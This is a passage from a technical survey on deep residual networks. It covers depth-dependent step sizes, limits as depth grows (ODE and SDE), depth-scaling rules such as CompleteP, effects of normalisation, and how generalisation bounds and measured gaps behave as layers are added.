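If each layer has independent random weights that are equally likely to be positive or negative, the dot product averages to zero. Marion, Fermanian and colleagues use this in *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime* (2022) to show that, for such weights, 1/√L is the only suitable power of L for the step size. With a larger step size the output explodes, and with a smaller one the network approaches the identity function. With a step size of 1/L and 1,000 layers, the output typically differs from the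 first state by at most about 3% of the first state's length. They also drew 10,000 random networks with a step size of 1/√L, 1,000 layers and 100 coordinates. In half of them, the output was between 1.21 and 1.34 times as long as the first state.

As the depth L grows, a network with independent Gaussian weights and a step size of 1/√L approaches the solution of a stochastic differential equation. Unlike a neural ODE, this equation has a Brownian motion term, which moves the state in random directions at every moment. These random movements do not average out, so two networks with different random weights compute different functions even at infinite depth.

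The cancellation fails if the corrections cannot be negative. *Understanding Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks via Feature Learning Dynamics* (Yao, Wu and Gao, 2025) shows that residual networks can diverge with depth, even at a step size of 1/√L, if they apply the ReLU at the end of each correction.

A uniform bound has to cover the worst network in the class. With a step size of 1/√L and a fixed cap on the weights, the class contains networks whose corrections all point in the same direction, so its complexity grows roughly as e^√L. The stability of a typical random network does not improve the bound unless the bound uses the randomness of the starting weights.

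The suitable step size also depends on how similar neighbouring layers are, because similar layers change the state in similar directions and their effects add up. Marion, Fermanian and colleagues varied this similarity with an index q, which is 1/2 for independent weights and close to 1 for smoothly varying ones. In networks with L = 1,000 layers, the boundary between exploding outputs and a network that acts as the identity was a step size of about 1/L^q. They then trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, tuning the learning rate for each setting. Networks with step sizes far above the boundary could not learn, but those below it learned about as well as those on it.

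### Whether trained weights vary smoothly with depth

Standard initial weights are independent across layers, so they do not vary smoothly with depth. *Asymptotic Analysis of Deep Residual Networks* (2022) compares them to white noise. Only their running sum, which behaves like a random walk, has a continuous limit.

In *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks* (2021), Cohen, Cont and colleagues tested whether training makes the weights smoother, using networks of up to 10,321 layers. In the fully connected networks, training adjusted the step size as well as the weights.

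With the tanh activation, the step size fell as L^(−0.7). The weights fell as L^(−0.3) on synthetic data and L^(−0.2) on MNIST, and after rescaling they varied smoothly with depth. At 1,000 layers, L^(−0.7) is 0.008, against 0.001 for 1/L and 0.032 for 1/√L, so these networks do not strictly satisfy the conditions of Huang and colleagues. But the growth factor in their recursion depends on the step size times the weights, which is of order 1/L on the synthetic data, so the same proof would cover those networks. On MNIST the product is of order L^(−0.9), and the growth factor becomes exp(c·L^0.1) for some constant c. The exponent c·L^0.1 only doubles between 10 and 10,000 layers.

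Cohen and colleagues also prove that the limit in the tanh case is a linear differential equation, because the inputs to tanh shrink towards zero, where tanh is almost a straight line. This differs from the neural ODE, in which the activation function remains.

In the ReLU networks, each layer learned its own step size, which could be negative because the corrections could otherwise only increase the state. The signs changed often from layer to layer. The product of step size and weights had a smooth trend plus noise of order 1/√L per layer. Removing the noise raised the training loss about tenfold on the synthetic data, so the noise was part of what the network had learned. Such networks violate both the smoothness condition and the condition that corrections be of order 1/L.

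In convolutional networks with 8 to 121 residual layers trained on CIFAR-10, the largest spectral norm of any layer's weights hardly changed as the networks got deeper, and neighbouring layers did not become more alike. The sum of the squared norms over all layers also stayed roughly constant. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a few layers have large weights while most have small ones, and that no differential equation describes the infinite-depth limit.

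This pattern may still be compatible with a bound that does not grow with depth. Each correction passes through two sets of weights, so the product of their norms limits how strongly it responds to its input. If the squared norms for each set, summed over all layers, stay below S, then the sum of these products is also below S by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The corrections can then multiply distances by at most e^S in total, however many layers there are. The recursion of Huang and colleagues uses row sums, which exceed spectral norms by at most a factor that depends on width but not on depth. A bound would also have to allow for not knowing in advance which layers will have large weights, and e^S may be large.

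### Whether training preserves smoothness

Neighbouring layers that start with similar weights have similar inputs and gradients, so training should keep their weights similar. *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (Sander, Ablin and Peyré, 2022) proves this for linear residual networks with a step size of 1/L. If neighbouring weights start within C₀/L of each other, they stay within C/L throughout training, where C does not depend on L.

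The theorem requires a very small starting loss. For uncorrelated inputs with variance 1, the matrix the network computes must start within about 0.04 of the best possible matrix in Frobenius norm. Under this condition, a network that starts as the identity can only learn a map very close to the identity.

*Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs* (Marion, Wu and colleagues, 2023) removes this restriction and extends the result to nonlinear networks with smooth activation functions. For any fixed training time, the weights of neighbouring layers stay within K/L of each other if they vary smoothly from layer to layer at the start. The paper's formula for K grows exponentially with training time, although the differences between layers grew much more slowly in its experiments.

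They also trained convolutional residual networks with a step size of 1/L on CIFAR-10, and judged smoothness by looking at plots of the weights.

| Activation | Starting weights | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Smooth after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | Same in every layer | 80.5% | 79.9% | Yes |
| GELU | Independent | 89.8% | 85.7% | No |
| ReLU | Same in every layer | 97.4% | 88.1% | No |
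| ReLU | Independent | 98.4% | 88.4% | No |

The smooth network has a gap of 0.6 percentage points, compared with 4 to 10 points for the others. It also has the lowest test accuracy, because it fits the training data much less well. Marion trained networks of 1,000 layers and 30 units per layer on MNIST, and similarly found that penalising the differences between neighbouring layers reduced the gap but did not improve the test loss. Smoothness therefore seems to limit overfitting, as his bound suggests, but these experiments give little reason to impose it in practice.

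### A limit without smooth weights

A network can approach a differential equation even if its individual weights are not smooth. *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets* (Chizat, 2025) proves this for ordinary independent starting weights, in networks where each layer sums the outputs of H hidden units and multiplies the sum by a factor of order 1/(LH).

At the start of training, such a network is close to the identity, in line with the calculation for random corrections. Gradient descent then shifts the weights systematically. Over a short stretch of layers, the state hardly changes while many nearly independent units act on it, so their combined effect is close to its average. That average varies smoothly with depth and determines the limiting equation. Chizat also shows that the units remain nearly independent during training.

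After a fixed number of gradient steps, the difference between the network's output and its limit is of order 1/L + 1/√(LH), so it shrinks as the depth L grows even if the number of hidden units per layer, H, stays fixed. In an experiment with one hidden unit per layer and 100 gradient steps, the formula 0.15/L + 0.22/√L fitted the measured error well. This formula gives an error of 0.024 at 100 layers and 0.007 at 1,000.

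This result fits Huang and colleagues' finite-depth theorem, which does not require smooth weights, better than it fits Marion's bound. Marion, Wu and colleagues found that independently initialised networks do not discretise a neural ODE, but their finding concerns individual weights, whereas Chizat's equation depends only on averages of the weights. As with Thorpe and van Gennip's theorem, the generalisation gap converges along with the networks if the loss is continuous, but Chizat does not bound the gap's limit.

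### Norm products of real layers

Residual layers are close to the identity, so they cannot satisfy a cap on the product of Frobenius norms. In a network the size of Marion's MNIST networks, identity layers alone give a product of 3.6 × 10⁷³⁸, and adding corrections of order 1/L hardly changes this figure.

The product of spectral norms can stay small as depth grows. It is 1 if every layer is the identity, and if each layer adds to the identity a matrix with spectral norm at most a/L, the product is at most e^a at any depth L. Not every layer in the convolutional networks of Cohen and colleagues meets this condition, because the largest norms do not shrink with L, but the bounded sums of squares would have a similar effect.

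Plain networks usually violate both caps before training begins. With the common starting variance of 2/H for H units per layer, the typical length of the signal stays constant, but the spectral norm of a wide layer is about 2.83, so the product of these norms over 100 layers is about 10⁴⁵. As with the step size, this worst case is far from the typical one, because each layer stretches only some directions by as much as 2.83, and those directions seldom line up across independent layers. In Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments, the product rose further as the training set grew.

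### What depth-scaling rules recommend

Researchers have proposed several rules for adjusting the step size and learning rate as a network gets deeper, so that settings tuned on a shallow network also work on a deep one. One rule, depth-μP, uses a step size of 1/√L. *Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recommends 1/L instead, as part of a set of rules called CompleteP.

The reason is how far the weights have to move during training. If each layer's weights move by an amount m in directions whose effects add up, the output changes by about L times the step size times m. With a step size of 1/√L, m needs to be only about 1/√L, or 0.03 at 1,000 layers, to change the output by order 1. A layer responds almost linearly to such small changes in its weights. Dey and colleagues call this lazy learning and argue that it wastes some of the benefit of depth and non-linearity. With a step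 size of 1/L, the weights have to move by order 1. Chizat also places 1/√L in the lazy regime and 1/L in the regime where features change the most.

Dey and colleagues compared the rules on transformers with 2 to 128 layers. The best learning rate and starting scale stayed roughly the same at every depth only under CompleteP, the rule with a step size proportional to 1/L. For models with 1.9 billion parameters, CompleteP needed 11.8% less computation than a rule with a step size of 1 when each used its best ratio of width to depth. With 179 layers, the saving was 34.4%.

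In CompleteP, each transformer layer adds two corrections, one from its attention block and one from its feedforward block. With the two-layer base model that Dey and colleagues used, the multiplier on each correction is 2/L, so the multipliers add up to 4 at any depth. If each correction counts as a layer, T in the notation of Huang and colleagues is 4. CompleteP therefore meets the step-size condition, but the bound is still uninformative, because the factor exp(2T·B²) is about 10¹⁴² with the row sums of 6.4 from the earlier example of random weights.

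Yao and colleagues keep the step size of 1/√L. For residual networks with one weight matrix per block, they prove that training under depth-μP has a limit as both width and depth go to infinity. This limit, which they call neural feature dynamics, consists of two linked stochastic differential equations, one for the features and one for the gradients.

Earlier work had found that depth-μP fails when a block contains more than one layer. Yao and colleagues trace the failure to the first layer of a two-layer block, whose features change less and less during training as L grows. In their experiments, raising that layer's learning rate with depth made settings transfer between depths again. Stability alone therefore does not settle the choice between 1/L and 1/√L, but only 1/L satisfies the conditions of the depth-uniform bounds.

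Marion, Fermanian and colleagues cite an experiment by Bachlechner and colleagues in which each transformer layer learned its own step size, and the values ended up near 1/L. But Cohen and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that imposing a step size of 1/L can reduce accuracy.

### How normalisation changes the conditions

Most deep networks contain normalisation layers, which complicate all of these conditions. Layer normalisation, which is standard in transformers, subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. Batch normalisation, common in image classifiers, does the same for each feature across a batch of training examples. Both usually then multiply the result by learned scale factors.

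Normalisation makes a step size of 1 act like a smaller one. In many transformers, each block normalises the state before computing its correction, so the correction's size does not depend on the state's length. Suppose every correction has length 1. After 100 corrections in random directions, the state has a length of about 10, so the next correction is about 10% of it. If the corrections all point the same way, the state has a length of about 100, and the next correction is about 1% of it. Similarly, Marion, Fermanian and colleagues cite De and Smith's finding that batch normalisation has about the same effect as a step size of 1/√L.

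This calculation suggests that later layers make relatively small corrections at the start of training. The same may not be true of trained language models, because training can enlarge the later corrections or make them cancel earlier ones.

Cancellation also affects the worst case. If the coordinates of a state have a standard deviation of 0.01, layer normalisation multiplies the differences between them by 100. A layer can therefore be very sensitive to small changes in a state whose coordinates are nearly equal. Without a lower limit on the standard deviation, or a constant added to it, normalisation has no finite Lipschitz constant, and the growth factor of 1 + c/L no longer applies.

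Caps on weight norms also lose much of their meaning in networks with normalisation. If normalisation directly follows a weight matrix, multiplying the whole matrix by 10 doesn't change the network's output. The same function can therefore have any product of weight norms, so a cap on that product doesn't rule out any functions. A meaningful condition would instead have to limit the learned scale factors and the sensitivity of the normalisation.

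Learned scale factors can also undo a small step size. Sander and colleagues multiplied the corrections of ResNet-101, a standard image classifier with batch normalisation, by 1/L. Its test accuracy stayed at 95.5% on CIFAR-10 and went from 77.8% to 77.9% on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The 1/L factor did not harm accuracy, but the learned scale factors inside the corrections could have grown to compensate for it. Checking the condition would require measuring the corrections after training.

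## What measurements show as layers are added

In most experiments with residual networks, the generalisation gap stays level or shrinks as layers are added, at least up to about a hundred layers. Most classical bounds on the gap, however, increase with depth. In one set of experiments, test loss eventually rose again as depth increased.

### Networks with a step size of T/L

To check their depth-uniform bound, Huang and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Each classifier had four consecutive blocks, each with L residual layers and a step size of T/L. They tried L = 3, 6, 12 and 24 with T = 6, and L = 4, 8, 16 and 32 with T = 8. They estimated the gap as test loss minus training loss.

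The gap did not increase with L on any of the three datasets. The curves for L = 12 and L = 24 largely overlapped throughout training, as did those for L = 16 and L = 32. The table gives the test accuracy for T = 6, in per cent.

| Dataset | n = 10,000, L = 6 | n = 10,000, L = 24 | n = 50,000, L = 6 | n = 50,000, L = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 92.9 | 92.9 | 95.8 | 95.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.4 | 84.9 | 92.8 | 93.6 |
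| CIFAR-100 | 49.2 | 53.4 | 72.5 | 74.7 |

Extra layers helped most on the hardest dataset, where they helped more with 10,000 examples than with 50,000. If depth caused overfitting, one would expect extra layers to help less with fewer examples.

With 32 layers per block, the network has 128 residual layers and a step size of 0.25, which is still far from infinite depth in the worst case. If every layer adds 0.25 times its input, a block multiplies its input by 1.25³², or about 1,260, while the infinite-depth limit for T = 8 is e⁸, or about 2,980. A block would need about 3,200 layers to come within 1% of that limit. The trained networks seem to approach their limit with far fewer layers, since doubling L from 16 to 32 hardly changed their generalisation gap.

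The experiments support the shape of the bound but not its size. Leaving aside the layers that connect the blocks, four blocks with T = 8 act like one network with T = 32. Even with weight limit B = 1, the factor exp(2T·B²) is about 6 × 10²⁷. With T = 6 per block, the factor is nine million times smaller, yet the deepest networks of the two kinds differ in CIFAR-100 accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Huang and colleagues also found that the gap shrank roughly as 1/√n, but they fitted the constant in front of 1/√n to the data, so this tests only the rate.

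### A thousand layers

Marion's networks on MNIST all had 1,000 layers, so his experiment tests the role that his bound gives to the differences between neighbouring layers, not the effect of adding layers.

In a first experiment, networks with larger differences between neighbouring layers had larger generalisation gaps. However, Marion trained these networks for different lengths of time, from 1 to 30 passes through the data, and longer training could increase both the differences and the gaps without one causing the other.

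The second experiment is more informative because it fixed the training time at 50 passes and changed only the penalty on the differences. Marion repeated it 20 times for each penalty strength. The penalty reduced the gap but not the test loss. Since the test loss is the training loss plus the gap, the training loss must have risen by at least as much as the gap fell.

Penalties that added up all the differences between neighbouring layers reduced the gap, but penalising only the largest difference did not, even though the bound depends on that difference. Marion's explanation is that a penalty on the maximum affects only a few weights at each training step.

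Cohen and colleagues trained networks ten times deeper, but to study how the weights scale with depth.

### Standard residual networks

Standard residual networks, whose step size is 1, do not meet the conditions of the depth-uniform bounds, but their generalisation gap can still fall with depth. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports CIFAR-10 results for six such networks that differ only in the number of residual layers per stage. The number in each network's name is its depth.

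| Network | Training error | Gap, percentage points | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0.16% | 7.5 | 0.27 million |
| ResNet-32 | 0.03% | 7.0 | 0.46 million |
| ResNet-44 | 0.01% | 6.3 | 0.66 million |
| ResNet-56 | 0.00% | 6.4 | 0.85 million |
| ResNet-74 | 0.00% | 6.2 | 1.14 million |
| ResNet-110 | 0.00% | 5.8 | 1.72 million |

With 10,000 test photographs, each gap has a standard error of about a quarter of a percentage point. The small rise between 44 and 56 layers could therefore be due to chance, but the fall from 7.5 to 5.8 is too large for that.

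Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler (2020), in *Increasing Depth Leads to U-Shaped Test Risk in Over-parameterized Convolutional Networks*, trained residual networks of up to 100 layers on 25,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, using the squared loss. At each of three widths, the test loss fell and then rose as they added layers. All the networks reached a training loss near zero, so the generalisation gap followed the same curve. Nichani and colleagues conclude that the rise comes from the capacity of the deeper networks and not from difficulty in training them.

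The two sets of results are hard to compare directly because Nichani and colleagues used half the photographs, a different network design, and the squared loss instead of the error rate. The depth at which performance starts to get worse may depend on all of these.

An older result also suggests that depth can harm generalisation. Kaiming He and colleagues, who introduced residual networks in 2015, trained networks of 110 and 1,202 layers on CIFAR-10. Nichani and colleagues point out that the 1,202-layer network generalised worse than shallower ones. This is consistent with depth-uniform bounds, which require only that the gap stays below a fixed value.

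### Why test loss might rise again

Nichani and colleagues used the neural tangent kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network to remove the effects of width and random starting weights. Such a network fits its training data exactly at every depth. With 500 training photographs of planes and trucks, the test loss again fell and then rose as depth increased.

They explain this with linear convolutional networks, whose kernel is a weighted sum of products of pixel pairs, with one pixel from each image. Suppose the network averages all the values in its last layer. With no convolutional layers, every pair has the same weight, so the kernel compares only the average brightness of the two images. As layers are added, pairs of pixels in different positions lose weight relative to pairs in the same position. At infinite depth, only same-position pairs remain, and the kernel ignores how neighbouring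 pixels relate. The best depth lies in between, where the kernel combines nearby pixels.

The change can be slow. For a one-dimensional image of 32 pixels and filters that cover three pixels, each layer at large depths reduces the relative weight of pixels 16 places apart by 0.8%, which halves it every 83 layers. For adjacent pixels, the weight halves about every 3,600 layers.

This explanation assumes that the network surrounds the image with zeros, as most do. If the network instead joins opposite edges, the linear kernel changes only in scale as depth grows. The theory identifies one way depth can do harm, but the residual networks that Nichani and colleagues trained are nonlinear and have finite width.

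In a different linear setting, depth helps. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorisation, which fits a product of L matrices to a set of measurements. It compares gradient descent with a method that draws weights at random and keeps those that fit the training data. As L increased, the random method generalised better and came closer to gradient descent. In this setting, most of the benefit of depth cannot come from gradient descent, because the random method does not use it.

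### Ranking networks by their bounds

A bound that is far too large could still be useful if it ranked networks correctly. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested this for more than 40 complexity measures, many taken from bounds, by training over 10,000 convolutional networks. The main comparison used 2,187 settings on CIFAR-10, which combined three values each of depth, width, batch size, learning rate, dropout, weight decay and optimiser. Training stopped when the loss reached about 0.01, so that the networks fitted the data equally well.

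Jiang and colleagues scored each measure by checking, for pairs of networks, whether the one with the higher value also had the larger gap. The score, Kendall's rank correlation, is 1 if this holds for every pair, −1 if it holds for none and 0 if the measure does no better than chance. The first column gives the scores for networks that differ only in depth.

| Measure | Depth only | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
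| VC dimension | −0.91 | −0.25 |
| Number of weights | −0.91 | −0.18 |
| Spectral norm bound | −0.91 | −0.54 |
| PAC-Bayes | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| PAC-Bayes, noise relative to weight size | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Path norm | 0.93 | 0.37 |

Deeper networks had smaller generalisation gaps in about 95% of the pairs. The first three measures increase with depth, so they rank almost all of these pairs in the wrong order. The spectral norm bound, which is similar to that of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, also ranked networks worse than chance for each of the other six choices.

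The path norm ranks networks of different depths almost perfectly, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because a rule that simply gives deeper networks a lower value does nearly as well. That rule would score 0.91, ordering about 95% of the pairs correctly, compared with about 97% for the path norm. Jiang and colleagues also measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much information each measure gives about the gap once one of the seven choices is known. The path norm's value was 0.03 when depth was known and between 0.10 and 0.13 when any other choice was known. Much of its success therefore comes from its relation to depth.

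The test also covered only a small range of depths. The networks had 6, 12 or 24 convolutional layers before the output layer, grouped into units of three. Each unit also halved the height and width of the image until a single pixel was left, so adding units changed more than the depth.

The last two columns of such a table are averages, so they can hide a measure's failures. Valle-Pérez and Louis describe a follow-up by Dziugaite and others, who found that a measure can rank networks correctly under some changes to training and badly under others.

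### Measures that change when the network does not

Zhang and Louis (2025) argue in *Position* that many measures are fragile, meaning that small changes in training alter them greatly while the test error stays about the same. Their main example is the path norm of ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, trained on small pictures of clothing. With the Adam optimiser and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm was around 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.001, it started between 100,000 and a million for small training sets and fell by a factor of 10,000 as the training set grew.

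Normalisation layers can make the size of a weight matrix irrelevant to the output. Zhang and Louis use this to construct two training runs that produce the same function at every step, although the weights grow much larger in one of them. Any measure that depends on the size of the weights then gives very different values for the same predictions. Jiang and colleagues had reduced this problem by merging each normalisation layer into the neighbouring weights before calculating their measures.

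Stability alone is not enough. Zhang and Louis find that measures based on the number of weights are very stable, but these measures ranked depth the wrong way round in the earlier comparison. A PAC-Bayes measure that was less sensitive to training gave almost the same values for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, although the test errors differed widely.

Turning these measures into guarantees has not helped much either. *Leveraging PAC-Bayes Theory and Gibbs Distributions for Generalization Bounds with Complexity Measures* (2024) computes bounds for networks drawn from a distribution that favours low values of a chosen measure. For every norm-based measure, the average bound was 1, the highest possible error rate.

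There may be a general reason for such failures. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) observes that VC, norm-based and many PAC-Bayes bounds use only the class of networks, the trained network and the training set, with no information about the data distribution or the training algorithm. Zhang and Louis summarise its main result as showing that no bound of this kind can be tight in all cases for overparameterised models.

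### A measure that falls as layers are added

*Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* proposes a measure that gets smaller in deeper networks. Like PAC-Bayes bounds, it starts from a prior distribution over networks. For a trained network f, let p be the prior probability of all networks whose losses are within a distance ε of those of f. Apart from constants and a small confidence term, the gap is at most

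ε + √( ln(1/p) / n ).

If a billionth of the prior lies that close to f, then ln(1/p) is 20.7 and the second term is 0.02 at n = 50,000. The value of p can differ between trained networks, so a simple network gets a better bound than a complicated one from the same class.

For a large network, p is far too small to estimate by drawing networks at random. The paper therefore derives an upper limit on ln(1/p), called the Riemannian dimension. This limit is a sum of one term per layer, and each term depends on the layer's effective rank, which is the number of directions in which the layer's input features vary enough to change the output by more than the chosen precision. L also appears inside logarithms. The total can stay bounded as L grows only if most layers have a very low effective rank.

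The six residual networks on CIFAR-10 seem to behave this way. Their Riemannian dimension rose from 8.8 million at 20 layers to 10.0 million at 32, then fell to 2.6 million at 110. The estimated VC dimension rose about 40-fold over the whole range. In the 110-layer network, most layers had an effective rank of zero.

Even so, the resulting bounds are vacuous. At n = 50,000, √(Riemannian dimension / n) is 13 for ResNet-20 and 7 for ResNet-110. Using the VC dimension instead gives 37 and 233.

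The calculated values are also not proven upper limits. The theorem covers fully connected networks and requires a measure of how strongly the output responds to changes in each layer. The experiments replace this sensitivity with a product of spectral norms. For a residual network, that product can be much too small if it includes only the norms of the corrections. If each of 50 corrections had a spectral norm of 0.5, the product would be about 10⁻¹⁵, although the skip connections pass the signal on at full strength. The calculated effective ranks could then be zero even if the features had not become simpler.

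The product can also be much too large. For fully connected networks with nine hidden layers on MNIST, the paper reports a spectral norm bound of at least 2 × 10¹⁵, while the measured gaps are about two percentage points.

### Non-vacuous bounds from compression

Jiang and colleagues wrote in 2019 that almost all existing bounds were vacuous for the networks in use. Compression is one way to avoid this. Suppose that a code fixed before training can store the network in k bits. The network is then one of at most 2ᵏ possibilities, and the bound for finite classes gives

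R(f) − R̂(f) ≤ √( (k·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

Depth does not appear in this formula. With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is below 20 percentage points if k is at most about 5,800 bits, or 720 bytes. However, the weights of ResNet-110 take up 55 million bits at 32 bits per weight.

Lotfi and others obtained non-vacuous bounds in 2022 by training only within a random subspace of the weight space, with far fewer dimensions than the network has weights. They also rounded the coordinates in this subspace to a few possible values, which further reduced the number of bits needed to describe them. With 1,000 coordinates of 4 bits each, k is 4,000 and the bound is about 17 percentage points, regardless of the number of layers.

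This bound on the gap is non-vacuous and uniform in depth, but it covers only the compressed network. That network's training error may be high, because its few coordinates limit how well it can fit the data. A guarantee on the expected error has to include that training error.

In Zhang and Louis's tests, the training error of the compressed networks was large and grew with n until it was close to their test error. The complexity term hardly changed as n grew, on either CIFAR-10 or MNIST. They conclude that the bounds are tight mainly because the compressed networks fit the training data poorly, whereas ordinary networks often reach almost zero training error. For very deep networks, the open question is therefore how well a network of fixed compressed size can fit the data as L increases.

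Compression also gives non-vacuous bounds for language models. Their usual loss has no upper limit, since a model can give the correct next word a probability close to zero. A standard remedy is to mix the model's predictions with a small share of uniform guessing. If the share is 1% and the vocabulary has 50,000 words, every word has a probability of at least 2 × 10⁻⁷, so the loss is at most about 15.4. Depth again affects the bound only through the compressed model's size and how well it predicts.

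### Non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds

A good choice of noise can make PAC-Bayes bounds non-vacuous. In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy adjusted both the weights and the amount of noise on each weight to make the bound as small as possible. The complexity term, a KL divergence, is then a sum over all the weights, and a weight adds nothing to it if its distribution after training is the same as in the prior. Extra layers therefore don't increase this term if their weights can stay as random as they were before training, but in most networks every layer has to pass on a usable signal. As with compression, the guarantee covers a modified network, here one with random noise in its weights.

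Valle-Pérez and Louis avoid the weights altogether and use the probability P that a network with random weights fits the whole training set. For two classes, their bound on the expected error is approximately

1 − exp( −ln(1/P) / n ).

If P is 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰ and n = 50,000, the bound is 6.7%. If the labels are random, P is typically no more than about 2⁻ⁿ, so the bound is at least about 50%, the error rate of guessing. This bound differs between true and random labels, unlike a bound that depends only on the architecture.

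The bound was non-vacuous in tests on 19 architectures and five image datasets, and it followed the test error as n changed. It also captured differences between architectures, such as how a network combines values from different parts of an image. But it applies to a network drawn at random from those that fit the data, not to the one that gradient descent returns. The estimate of P also relies on an approximation for infinitely wide networks, which leaves out feature learning and any effect of the optimiser.

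Depth enters this bound only through P, so the bound can rise or fall as layers are added. In the chaotic phase that Xiao and colleagues describe, a very deep network with random weights may give unrelated outputs even for similar inputs. If its outputs for different inputs become independent and equally likely to be right or wrong, P is 2⁻ⁿ and the bound rises to 50%, even with true labels. This agrees with the chance-level test accuracy Xiao and colleagues measured for such networks.

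Estimates without guarantees can follow the gap more closely. *The Dynamics of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2025) estimates the gap from how the loss changes when some training examples are left out. For a fully connected network trained on 2,000 small photographs, the estimate stayed close to the measured gap throughout training. The estimate used 100 altered versions of the training set, so applying it to networks with thousands of layers would take a lot of computation.
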